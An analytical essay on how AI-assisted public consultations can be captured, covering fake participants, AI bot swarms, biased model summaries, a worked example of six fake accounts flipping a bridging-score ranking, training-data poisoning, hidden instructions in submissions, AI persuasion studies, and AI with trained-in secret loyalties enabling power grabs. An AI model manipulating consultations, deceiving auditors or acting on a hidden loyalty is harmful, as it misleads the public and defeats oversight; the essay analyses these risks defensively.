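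Forethought's examples of robustly good tools suggest a rough test for choosing what to build. A tool passes if outsiders can see how people are using it and nearly everyone can use it. Open facilitation and charter tech pass. Structured transparency does fairly well because it keeps the records secret but exposes powerful institutions to scrutiny. Confidential negotiation and monitoring fail the first requirement because their usefulness depends on secrecy. The test therefore can't distinguish a secret arms-control inspection from a secret cartel. Forethought says it isn't yet confident which tools are best.

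Looking at what the parties have agreed would separate them better. For example, the law could require AI auditors to tell a competition authority which questions they had been hired to answer, without handing over the companies' data. Criminals would ignore the requirement, but large companies with offices and bank accounts would find that harder. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which reported similar worries from a meeting of researchers in 2025, recommends moving from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones as the tools mature. That is a sensible way to find technical faults, but it would reveal less about collusion, because people have little reason to form a cartel when the stakes are low.

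## How could narrow interests capture these tools, and what would stop them?

Once governments and companies start to follow the results of a consultation, anyone with money at stake has a reason to steer those results. A narrow group can do this at five points: when someone sets the question, when people take part, when a model summarises what they said, when a rule combines their votes, and when an authority decides what to do about the result. A defence at one point does little to protect the others. For example, counting the votes accurately doesn't help if most of the voters are fake.

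### Setting the question

Suppose a government consults the public about AI companions, and a company that makes them wants as few rules as possible. If the company persuades officials to ask only what kind of reminders lonely users should get, it rules out a daily time limit without having to change any answers. It then has the same power as a chair who picks the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

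Wording can have a similar effect. In 2025, the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California proposed fees on new gas heaters and sales targets for electric ones. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that some opponents called this a mandate, although officials pointed out that people could still buy gas heaters. A survey about a "heat pump mandate" would have measured opposition to a rule that nobody had proposed.

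Clear evidence that someone chose a question corruptly is hard to find, perhaps because a missing question leaves few traces. Companies that consult the public about their own products write the questions themselves, so they don't need to corrupt anybody. Landemore suggests that AI companies ask their users, "What do you want this technology to do for you, if anything?" If a company dropped "if anything", the question would still sound natural, but it would no longer invite people to answer "nothing".

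One defence is to let opposing groups write their own versions of a question. The organiser then gives each version to a random share of participants and publishes all the results. Participants should also be able to add questions, and the organiser should list the ones it removes and explain why. But none of this helps if no consultation takes place, and a company that expects the public to demand a time limit may do best by preventing one.

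### Inventing participants

Fake participation is older than LLMs. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that used dead people's identities to create an impression of enthusiasm, and other bots that hijacked living people's identities.

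Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Bath have measured a British case more precisely. In late 2023, the UK government consulted the public on tobacco and vaping and received 118,756 responses. The health department identified 90,835 of them, or 76 per cent, as fraudulent. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* reports that the fraudulent responses arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses. All but two of them chose the same answer, opposing restrictions on disposable vapes.

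Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that 79.6 per cent of the valid respondents supported the restrictions. If they all answered that question, the unfiltered data would have shown support of about 19 per cent. Officials seem to have excluded the fake responses from their count, since Lynne Neagle, then a Welsh deputy minister, reported 27,921 responses, exactly the number left after removing the fakes. The researchers could not establish who had organised the campaign. Britain later banned disposable vapes.

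The bots only ticked multiple-choice boxes, according to Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026). A simple script can do that, although some newspapers called them "AI bots". Officials protected the consultation from this huge but crude attack, but they might find it much harder to catch bots that write original answers from thousands of different addresses.

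The Southern California heater rules are a better-known example of suspected AI involvement, but the evidence is weaker. The regulator received more than 20,000 opposing comments before its board rejected the rules seven to five. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator contacted 172 people named on comments. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it.

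A later Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), correctly says that a majority of respondents denied sending the comments, but that majority was three people. CiviClick denies using AI in this campaign. It is unclear whether the comments changed the result. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and many people at the board's meeting worried about costs.

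In principle, the number of comments shouldn't sway a regulator much. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both read and answered public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US federal law on rule-making doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and emphasizes the substance of distinct arguments. If an agency follows this approach, a campaign gains little by sending it the same letter 20,000 times. In Polis and similar tools, however, the number of people who take a position directly affects the results, so fake participants can achieve more there than in a traditional consultation.

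### Real people in organised campaigns

Many suspicious responses come from real people. CiviClick's chief executive said the heater campaign contacted more than half a million people in the region. Even if all 20,000 messages were genuine, they would come from about 4 per cent of the people one side had chosen to contact.

Campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging. Planning Magazine describes a British AI service that lets a resident submit one objection to housing projects, then automatically sends it to every project under review.

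Banning campaigns that supply prewritten letters would be unfair to people who agree with those letters. But the number of responses mainly shows how well a campaign organised its supporters. Officials can read the campaign's argument once and take it seriously without treating the number of copies as a measure of public opinion.

### AI swarms

AI may make fake participants much harder to distinguish from real ones. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) describes groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Existing detection methods usually look for accounts that behave too similarly, but a swarm could give each account its own slang, history and posting times. It could also test thousands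 of messages to find the most effective ones.

The researchers warn that a swarm could manufacture consensus by having accounts in rival communities support the same idea. People often judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's judgement is useful only if its members form their views independently. The tactic is especially dangerous to bridging systems because they reward agreement between opposing camps.

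Much of this is still a forecast. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are emerging, but finds no proof that anyone has widely deployed fully autonomous swarms. Earlier campaigns also had limited reach. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But a consultation with a few thousand participants is a far smaller target than a national election.

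### Lotteries and proof of personhood

Choosing participants by lottery makes fake identities much less useful. Suppose a campaign gets 1,000 fake names onto a register of a million. An open website might count all 1,000, but a random draw of 500 names from the register would usually include none of them.

Lotteries are more vulnerable after the draw, because people can decline. Suppose the 1,000 are real people with a strong interest in the result, such as employees of companies that make AI companions. If the organisers invite everyone on the register, and all 1,000 accept but only 1 per cent of the others do, the employees will make up about 9 per cent of the volunteers, roughly 90 times their share of the population. Such a low acceptance rate is plausible, given the response rate for Taiwan's 2024 assembly, and balancing the group by age and region wouldn't correct the employees' overrepresentation.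 Paying participants would help by attracting people with less interest in the subject, and organisers could ask about financial ties. They could also keep members' names private until the end, because a panel of 40 is easy to lobby.

An open consultation can't rely on a lottery, so its organisers may want proof of personhood, a way to check that each participant is one real person. Typically, an issuer checks someone once, perhaps by looking at a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them a digital credential. With suitable cryptography, a website can confirm that the credential is valid and hasn't already been used to vote, without learning whose it is.

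Verifying participants would make it far more expensive to submit 90,000 fake responses. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks create privacy risks, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers prefer systems that let verified people post anonymously and recheck them from time to time.

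Even a well-designed system for verifying participants may discourage the people whose views matter most. A lonely man might discuss his AI companion in an anonymous survey but stay silent if he first has to show his passport, because he can't check that his name will be deleted. A credential also can't show who wrote the answer, since its owner could rent it to a campaign or let an AI agent use it. For many consultations, simpler checks on where responses come from and how fast they arrive may be the better choice, at least until attackers learn to evade them.

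### Whose values shape the summary?

Even if every participant in a consultation is genuine, an AI system that summarises their responses may misrepresent them. It may leave out some arguments or make others sound more reasonable, and its owner may not know.

The Economist gave 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The magazine placed the answers on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from economic and physical security to personal freedom. According to Landemore, some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey, and the models' answers tended to cover a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world.

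The models also disagreed with one another. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) reproduces parts of The Economist's article, including the models' answers on whether very rich people usually deserve their success. Grok mostly agreed that they do, ChatGPT partly agreed, Claude partly disagreed and DeepSeek disagreed. When The Economist asked the models questions in English from a survey of American voters, most of them leaned left.

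These are a model's answers about its own views, and a model that gives secular answers may still summarise a religious objection fairly. An organiser could test this by writing matched pairs of comments that make the same demand, one for religious reasons and one for secular reasons, adding them to a set of real comments, and counting how often each reason appears in the summary.

The language of a comment may also matter. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, asked four models 260 questions from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers depended more on the language than on the model. The Economist describes a study in which Hannah Waight and her colleagues put political questions to OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more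 its language tilted the answers in favour of its government. A global consultation that summarises comments in their original languages could therefore give some governments extra influence even if they submit no comments.

Outsiders can also try to influence a model through its training data. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles are probably meant to be collected by software that gathers text for training LLMs.

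### Several models instead of one

Using several models can guard against omissions, but it helps less if the models tend to leave out the same things. Suppose each of three models has a 20 per cent chance of leaving out a particular objection. The chance that all three leave it out is 0.8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but still 20 per cent if they always leave it out together.

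Models from rival companies, or even rival countries, aren't necessarily independent. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries and found that American values persist in the Chinese models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *AI Worldviews*, notes that in The Economist's results OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were very similar, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model differed widely. Organisers should therefore choose models by testing whether they make different mistakes, instead of picking one from each company.

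Landemore sees another advantage in having models debate a draft, because their disagreements might leave a record of abandoned positions. With a single model, the draft and its justification both come from one interested party. She acknowledges that a few companies would still control all the models. People therefore need to be able to compare the summary with the original comments.

### Six accounts that change the winner

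Even if every comment is summarised fairly, a few fake votes can change which statement ranks first. In the earlier example, 100 people voted on two statements about AI companions. Statement A, that adults should be free to use companions as much as they like, had more support overall. But statement B, that companions should let users set their own reminders to see friends, had the higher bridging score.

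Suppose a company that makes companions creates six fake accounts, and Polis sorts them all into the group of 20. The fake accounts agree with A and disagree with B.

| | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in smaller group | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 72 | 4 of 20 | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| B before | 52 | 13 of 20 | 53/82 × 14/22 = 0.41 |
| A after | 72 | 10 of 26 | 73/82 × 11/28 = 0.35 |
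| B after | 52 | 13 of 26 | 53/82 × 14/28 = 0.32 |

A now ranks first on the bridging score. By comparison, reversing A's 76 to 65 lead over B in total support would take twelve fake accounts supporting only B. In this example, the score that protects a minority from being outvoted is also easier to rig than total support.

The calculation assumes that the groups stay fixed, but Polis would regroup everyone after the new votes and might not put the fake accounts in the smaller group. To join it, they would have to vote like its members on most other statements. If they ended up in the group of 80 instead, the company would need 76 accounts to put A ahead. An attacker therefore has to understand the smaller group well enough to imitate it. An LLM could help with this if the organiser published the votes while the consultation was still open.

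Open code and data let outsiders check the calculation, but they also show attackers where a few accounts would have the most effect. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule before voting starts and the votes after it ends. Publishing the votes can still threaten privacy, because a person who knows how a neighbour voted on several unusual statements may be able to find the rest of the neighbour's votes.

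Organisers could also publish the smallest number of added accounts that would change the winner. If six accounts could overturn a lead, organisers should look more closely at who is in the smaller group. This check helps them decide where to look for fake accounts, though it doesn't identify which accounts are fake.

### Deciding what happens next

An authority can misuse an honest result by acting only on the parts it likes, as an AI company can if it keeps a veto over public proposals. Suspicions of fraud also give it an excuse to ignore the result. After many people opposed higher prices for vape liquid in an EU consultation, an organisation called Impact Unfiltered warned of fake responses, and one of its members suggested that the European Commission "disregard the consultation results". An opinion piece in The Critic rejected the claim, citing an analysis by Clearing The Air, a website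 about reducing the harm from smoking, that found little repeated text and no suspicious surges of responses.

That analysis is good evidence against simple bots but weaker evidence against LLMs, which can easily vary their wording. Both sides also have strong views on vaping. If officials can't tell which responses are genuine, someone may dismiss a real vaper's response because it sounds machine-written.

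Génération sans tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* makes a similar accusation about AI, but also says that manufacturers mobilised their customers. Those customers are still members of the public, even if a company encouraged them to respond for its own profit. Officials need to account for the company's influence while respecting the customers' right to be heard.

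Governments can make it harder to invent excuses for discarding responses by deciding in advance which ones they will exclude. For example, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK* explains. A government that explains how it applies this rule can openly discount a tobacco company's response, without falsely claiming that the company's customers are bots. It should also publish how many responses it removed and why. In the British vaping case, Génération sans tabac credits a newspaper, the Mirror, with revealing the scale of the fraud in 2024.

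Publishing the reasons for refusing proposals can also help guard against capture. If a ministry rejects a time limit for AI companions as hard to enforce, critics can check whether it applied the same standard to the proposals it accepted. Officials can still invent a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, but this is harder to do consistently for 50 proposals than for one.

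### Owning the only channel

A company or government that runs the whole consultation can steer it without faking anything. It can write the question, invite the people most likely to agree, supply the AI that explains the issue and summarises the answers, and choose which results to announce. Landemore wants AI companies to use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people because no government can reach so many so quickly. But a few companies would then make all these choices.

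The owner could also change participants' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. On average, the debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters.

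The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI's advantage disappeared only when it had to write at human speed and keep its messages as short as the debaters'. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

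AI also did better than professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about whether one conversation could permanently change a person's politics, but a consultation's owner needs the effect to last only until the participant votes.

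The participants had volunteered for paid online studies, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. An assistant instructed to explain an issue fairly would presumably change people's views less. The experiment with slower AI suggests that limiting an assistant to short replies could help, though it might make the assistant less informative. Another option is to give each side its own AI advocate, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access, the companies that supply the models can decide which positions the models will argue for.

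### From consultations to concentrated power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that people who want to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of these people's work instead. It might be openly loyal to the head of a government or company, or its developers might have trained a secret loyalty into it.

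A biased consultation is far less serious than a coup, but AI could remove a similar safeguard against it. Human moderators, translators and clerks can object to an unfair instruction or tell a journalist about it, and assembly members in Snohomish County could argue with their human facilitators. If one company's AI does all these jobs, there may be nobody in a position to notice an unfair instruction. A leader who controlled such a system could also present its output as the will of the people and use it to justify taking more power.

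Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that lobbyists already have great influence over ordinary politics. Takemura reports that before a vote on heater rules in Southern California, a gas company and its allies spread misleading information and encouraged mayors to oppose the rules. The University of Bath's *Big Tobacco resorts to old tricks* describes a study of 43 documents that tobacco and nicotine companies and related organisations submitted about a proposed law in Britain, which found well-established tactics for resisting regulation. Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI persuasion should be compared with the often misleading advocacy it would replace, and that cheap AI could help small charities compete with richer opponents.

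This is the right comparison, and some AI tools would probably do well by it. A randomly chosen panel with an imperfect AI summary may well represent Los Angeles better than 20,000 emails and a meeting attended by about 250 people. But lobbyists usually have opponents with a reason to expose them, and lobbying leaves records that outsiders can sometimes obtain. The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to investigate the heater campaign. Nobody could investigate a private company's consultation that way unless the company agreed or the law required it to open its records.

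### What an auditor would need

Outside audits can partly make up for this. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, for example, asks leading models to choose between thousands of pairs of people, companies and countries, then ranks each model's preferences. This could reveal a model that favours its maker, but an auditor would need to test separately whether the model also summarises comments in its maker's favour.

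Small biases would be the hardest to find. Suppose 54 per cent of the public favour a time limit for AI companions. If the owner's choice of whom to invite, the assistant's explanation and the wording of the question each lower measured support by two points, the majority will appear to be a minority of 48 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting a two-point effect, an auditor would need about 10,000 trials of each of the two versions being compared. That many trials would be affordable for testing a model's summaries but very expensive for testing how an assistant affects people.

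The auditor would also need access to the version of the model that participants use, including its hidden instructions, and the right to submit test comments without warning. Otherwise the owner could give the auditor a fair version and the public a different one. Someone other than the owner should choose and pay the auditor, which may be hard to arrange if the owner is a government.

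## How much authority should the results have?

Even if independent auditors find a consultation fair, the government or company behind it has to decide how binding the results should be. If an assembly recommends a daily time limit for AI companions, the government could treat this as a suggestion, a law, or something in between.

The "democracy levels" framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues developed for decisions about AI, treats authority as a matter of degree. It describes a scale from advice, where whoever already holds power still decides, to binding power, where the public process decides. For the companion assembly, a rough version of such a scale might look like this:

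| What the government promises | What happens to the time limit |
|---|---|
| To read the recommendation | Officials can drop it without telling anyone |
| To reply to it | Officials can drop it but must publish their reasons |
| To adopt it unless a stated exception applies | It takes effect unless, for example, it conflicts with existing law |
| To obey it | It takes effect even if ministers dislike it |

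OpenAI's 2025 study on the Model Spec belongs near the advisory end, because participants weren't even entitled to a reply. Ireland's process on abortion combined an assembly that was entitled to a reply with a referendum whose result was binding.

How much influence people have depends on who picks the question as well as on how binding the result is. A company that promises to obey its users' vote on the colour of an icon gives them less influence than one that only consults them on whether to release a model.

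### A global text without courts

Landemore wants to start near the advisory end, on a global scale. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society. Landemore objects that the statement gives the public no part in the steering. She would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there isn't time. She therefore asks AI companies to start with the people they already reach, including more than a billion monthly users of ChatGPT. Her plan has three tiers:

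1. **A consultation by chatbot.** LLMs ask people around the world what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models turn the answers into a short interim draft. They also report results by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy and an African or Indian emphasis on development both remain visible.
2. **Live online deliberation.** Participants talk to one another, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
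3. **Assemblies.** Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global citizens' assembly that the United Nations would convene. It could ratify, amend or replace the text.

The world would at least have the models' draft if AI advances very quickly, and people would have time to improve on it if AI advances more slowly.

Landemore compares the authority of the final text to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and states that ignored it would damage their reputations. They might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable arrangements for buying chips. Those penalties would work only if powerful governments agreed to impose them, so the text would need their support before it could put pressure on other states.

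Timing is also a problem. The UN General Assembly adopted the declaration in 1948, and governments later wrote treaties that made many of its rights binding on the states that joined. A draft from AI companies would begin without that backing. Landemore says such a text gains weight over decades, yet she wants a fast consultation because there may be only a few years. If she is right about the hurry, the draft needs some authority much sooner, which companies could give it by promising in advance to follow certain parts.

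### Do early constitutions excuse a poor start?

A consultation of chatbot users would leave out billions of people, and Landemore accepts that this would limit its legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions.

This precedent shows that a text can become legitimate after a bad start, but not that it deserved authority over the people it excluded in the meantime. American women waited until 1920 for a constitutional guarantee that their sex would not bar them from voting, more than 130 years after the states ratified the Constitution. A similar delay would be much worse for decisions about AI that nobody can reverse. Today's organisers can also do what the eighteenth-century founders didn't and invite a random sample of people, including those who never use a chatbot.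 Anthropic's survey gives a reason to include them, since Americans who used AI at work every day were less worried about job losses than those who never did.

The precedent therefore supports a provisional text better than a permanent one. The organisers could set a date on which the draft would lapse unless a global assembly had ratified it. Without a deadline, companies that were comfortable with the draft would have little reason to pay for the slower stages.

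The companies would also be helping to write rules for themselves, as Landemore acknowledges. She suggests having several models debate the draft and having the UN guarantee that companies don't end up owning the process. But the UN would convene only the concluding assembly. By then the companies would have a considerable advantage, because they would have asked the questions and produced the text that everyone else was amending.

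Landemore needs the companies for their reach, which they could provide without controlling the rest of the process. ChatGPT could display the invitation while an independent body wrote the questions, stored the answers and chose the models that summarised them. This would still exclude people who don't use chatbots, but it would remove the companies' easiest ways of steering the result.

### Elected governments already have a mandate

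Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine that published Landemore's essay, supports her plan. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, he welcomes a remark by Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's head of global affairs, that "democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances". A sceptic could use the same remark against Landemore, because democracies already have elected governments to set those terms.

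On this view, a parliament has authority that no consultation can match. Every adult citizen can vote for its members and vote them out, and in many countries courts can review its laws. Its members also have to weigh one goal against another, whereas a panel on AI companions can recommend an expensive inspection service without deciding which hospital budget the money should come from. If the panel could overrule parliament, a few dozen unelected people would have more power than millions of voters.

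A common reply is that people have little trust in government. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, but that respondents in one survey trusted independent experts more than they trusted the federal government or industry. Rose works on AI at IBM and wrote the article in a personal capacity. The finding matters, but people can distrust a government and still accept its right to make law. Democrats and independents in that survey trusted the federal government significantly less than Republicans did, which Rose thinks is probably because Republicans control it. Some of them may distrust the current officeholders more than the office, and an election can replace officeholders.

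National borders are a more serious difficulty. American law can shape a chatbot used by Kenyans, who can't vote in American elections, and many governments don't hold fair elections. An elected mandate is therefore a strong reason to keep a national consultation advisory, as Revel and Pénigaud also recommend for AI-assisted judgements, but it doesn't establish who may decide for the world.

### What a language model can't settle

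The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reach the question of authority by asking what democracy is for. They name six values:

| Value | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has equal standing and an equal right to contribute |
| Authorisation | People control those who use power on their behalf and can hold them to account |
| Participation | Citizens can take part in political life, which is part of living well |
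| Conciliation | Opponents find compromises, and the losers have reason to accept the result |
| Transformation | People can change their preferences by engaging with one another |
| Collective intelligence | Decisions draw on what many different people know |

They consider equality, authorisation and participation valuable in themselves, and the others for what they help a society achieve. They then judge four uses of LLMs against the list.

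*Summarising* could serve all six values, because a government can't respond to submissions that nobody has time to read. But Lazar and Manuali want LLMs to meet a higher standard than human clerks. Clerks have different biases, which may partly cancel out, while a single model can repeat the same bias in every consultation. An inaccurate summary also gives the losing side an excuse to reject the outcome.

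They see the most danger in *aggregating* views into a statement or decision. People on the losing side of a majority vote can check the count but can't inspect how an LLM weighed opinions to produce a consensus statement, and another run might have produced a different one. When a lot is at stake, participants would also have a reason to hide instructions to the model in their submissions.

They doubt that politics lacks possible compromises. Brexit supports this view. The 2016 ballot offered no compromise, but politicians later proposed several, and in 2019 the House of Commons voted on a range of options and rejected them all. Better drafting would not have removed the conflict of interests behind those votes.

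*Representing* people with AI agents would undermine participation even if the agents were perfectly accurate, because delegating politics to software wouldn't develop citizens' civic virtue or give them the chance to change their minds by meeting their opponents.

Using AI to *facilitate* discussion seems mostly harmless to Lazar and Manuali, but they expect only modest benefits. They think it is harder to find people willing to spend a weekend deliberating than to find moderators. They also suspect that people compromise more readily face to face, though they note that some supporters of online deliberation disagree.

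They conclude that any procedure for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities can meet these conditions, but an LLM currently can't, and they think it arguably never will. They would rather use LLMs in the informal public sphere, where people find information and argue without making official decisions. For example, an LLM could translate a debate for someone who struggles with the national language, or rank social media posts in a way that discourages extremism.

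This is a strong argument against treating an AI-written statement as the decision. The evidence on LLMs' errors comes from older models, but the argument about losers doesn't depend on it, since even a more accurate model may give the losers nothing they can check. The argument has less force where an LLM only drafts options and people then vote, as participants did on the Habermas Machine's final statements, because anyone can recount the votes. Drafting the options still gives the LLM power over the agenda, so participants should be able to put their own wording on the ballot.

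Lazar and Manuali also warn against relying too much on successful trials. Participants typically discuss questions that barely affect them, without party pressure, and almost any democratic method would look good in those conditions. A trial in which participants stood to lose money or rights would better show whether people accept a result that goes against them.

### Practice for citizens

A faster consultation could leave citizens less able to govern themselves. This is the main concern of DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies. *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, by its researchers Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), argues that assemblies exercise seven skills that weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (which includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

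The researcher David Krakauer calls a tool complementary if people keep the skill when they stop using the tool, as people who learn arithmetic with an abacus can still do it without one. He calls a tool competitive if the skill declines. A chatbot that asks someone to examine her own values before a discussion may be complementary, but one that infers her views from her age and income is competitive, because she doesn't have to reflect on them herself.

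DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* separates automation by what it costs participants:

- Transcription, translation and scheduling cost them almost nothing, because people don't become better at deliberating by doing these jobs.
- A first-pass summary does some of their thinking for them, which may be acceptable if they then question and revise it.
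- Automating facilitation, or the work of making sense of what the group has said, removes the activity that makes the exercise deliberation.

Taiwan's 2024 assembly, which was moderated by software, is hard to judge. Chwalisz and colleagues count AI moderators as a competitive use when they rigidly control who speaks and for how long. But a smaller assembly with human moderators would have given fewer people practice at deliberating, though the practice might have been better for each of them.

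There is better evidence that assemblies build skills than that AI erodes them. DemocracyNext cites research in which participants became more tolerant of other views and more engaged in politics. It acknowledges that nobody has run the necessary tests on most AI tools, so it has to reason from general principles. A direct test would have some groups deliberate with an AI tool and others without it, then have all of them deliberate on a new question without AI.

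The benefit has also reached few people so far. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 assemblies worldwide. If each had 100 members, they would have trained about 100,000 people, fewer than live in many towns. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding how to run an assembly than how much power to give it. It does bear on authority in one way, because members who have worked through the reasons themselves can defend their recommendation in public. If an AI did that work, they may only be able to say that they agreed with it.

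### Who would supervise the tools?

Weinberg (2026) is more optimistic about the technology. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, he argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist but public institutions can't govern them. Agencies with few technical staff write requirements that vendors interpret loosely. Officials then waive their right to audit the software or rarely exercise it. There are international norms for monitoring election technology but no established standard for AI in deliberation. As a result, private companies with no democratic mandate decide which voices a summary emphasizes.

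He imagines a state that asks residents about healthcare and gets 15,000 responses in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The AI report puts Spanish speakers' concerns about undocumented residents into a general category called "access and affordability". It also presents a split between supporters of rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement on more infrastructure. Neither the residents nor the organisers could easily spot these errors. If the report were only advice, legislators might still learn about the split from their constituents, but if it were binding, the errors would go straight into policy.

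Weinberg recommends showing participants how the software categorised their contributions and letting them correct a summary before it reaches officials. He would also allow only tools that protect dissenting views about as well as human summarisers do. That is a fair standard, but applying it would first require measuring how many dissenting views human summarisers lose.

It could take years to set up certification bodies and train auditors, but Landemore wants a draft within months. Both timetables can work if the results are given more authority as more checks are in place. A quick consultation could suggest topics for debate now, while a government would wait for an independent audit before promising to adopt any results.

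### One direction or many?

A single global text may be the wrong goal. Pluralists would prefer many bodies to set different directions for different AI systems. Tang made part of this case in a conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, saying that nobody wants OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". Tang looked forward to people fine-tuning and running models that serve their own communities. In another conversation from the ministry, Tang told Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, that global deliberation would have to work at several levels at once.

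Letting communities set their own rules would limit the damage from mistakes and capture. If one city adopts a foolish rule for AI companions, its neighbours can learn from the result, and a company that captures one assembly doesn't control the others. People who dislike their community's rule may also be able to use a system that follows another community's.

But not everyone can leave their community. A teenager may have to use whichever AI companion her parents or school approve, so she needs some protection that her community can't remove. Local choice also fails when one community's decisions harm others, for example if its model helps someone attack computers elsewhere. Communities can set their own directions only if some wider authority enforces limits on how they affect each other.

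### Where global efforts stand

Governments could discuss those limits at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance". Its supporters include Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, India's Digital Empowerment Foundation and Ugandan Women in AI.

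The campaign launched a whitepaper that summer, and on 31 July it published recommendations for supporting a citizens' track at the next Dialogue. It then scheduled workshops for September, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies on AI. The toolkit could be useful whatever the UN does. But a campaign can't give an assembly's results official standing, so any influence they have on the Dialogue depends on what governments and the UN agree to do with them.

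Tang's latest proposals on this question come from an interview with Kevin Frazier for the legal publication Lawfare on 7 October. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) starts from the limits of polling, which gives only a broad indication of how the public might judge different regulations. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Yeah, No*, a newsletter that summarises the interview, Tang wants every assembly to name at the outset who must act on its recommendations. Tang also wants leading AI companies to publish how they handle public input and to pay for communities to evaluate their systems. AI would do clerical work, but people would recruit the participants, make the decisions and respond to the assembly. This is close to DemocracyNext's position, and notable because Tang helped launch vTaiwan, which relies heavily on software.

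The interview also answers the worry that assemblies are too slow for AI. Companies replace their models within weeks, but the question of who is responsible when a system fails changes much more slowly. An assembly can therefore choose the outcomes it wants and the tests a model should pass, and keep them for years. This works less well in an emergency, which is the case Landemore has in mind.

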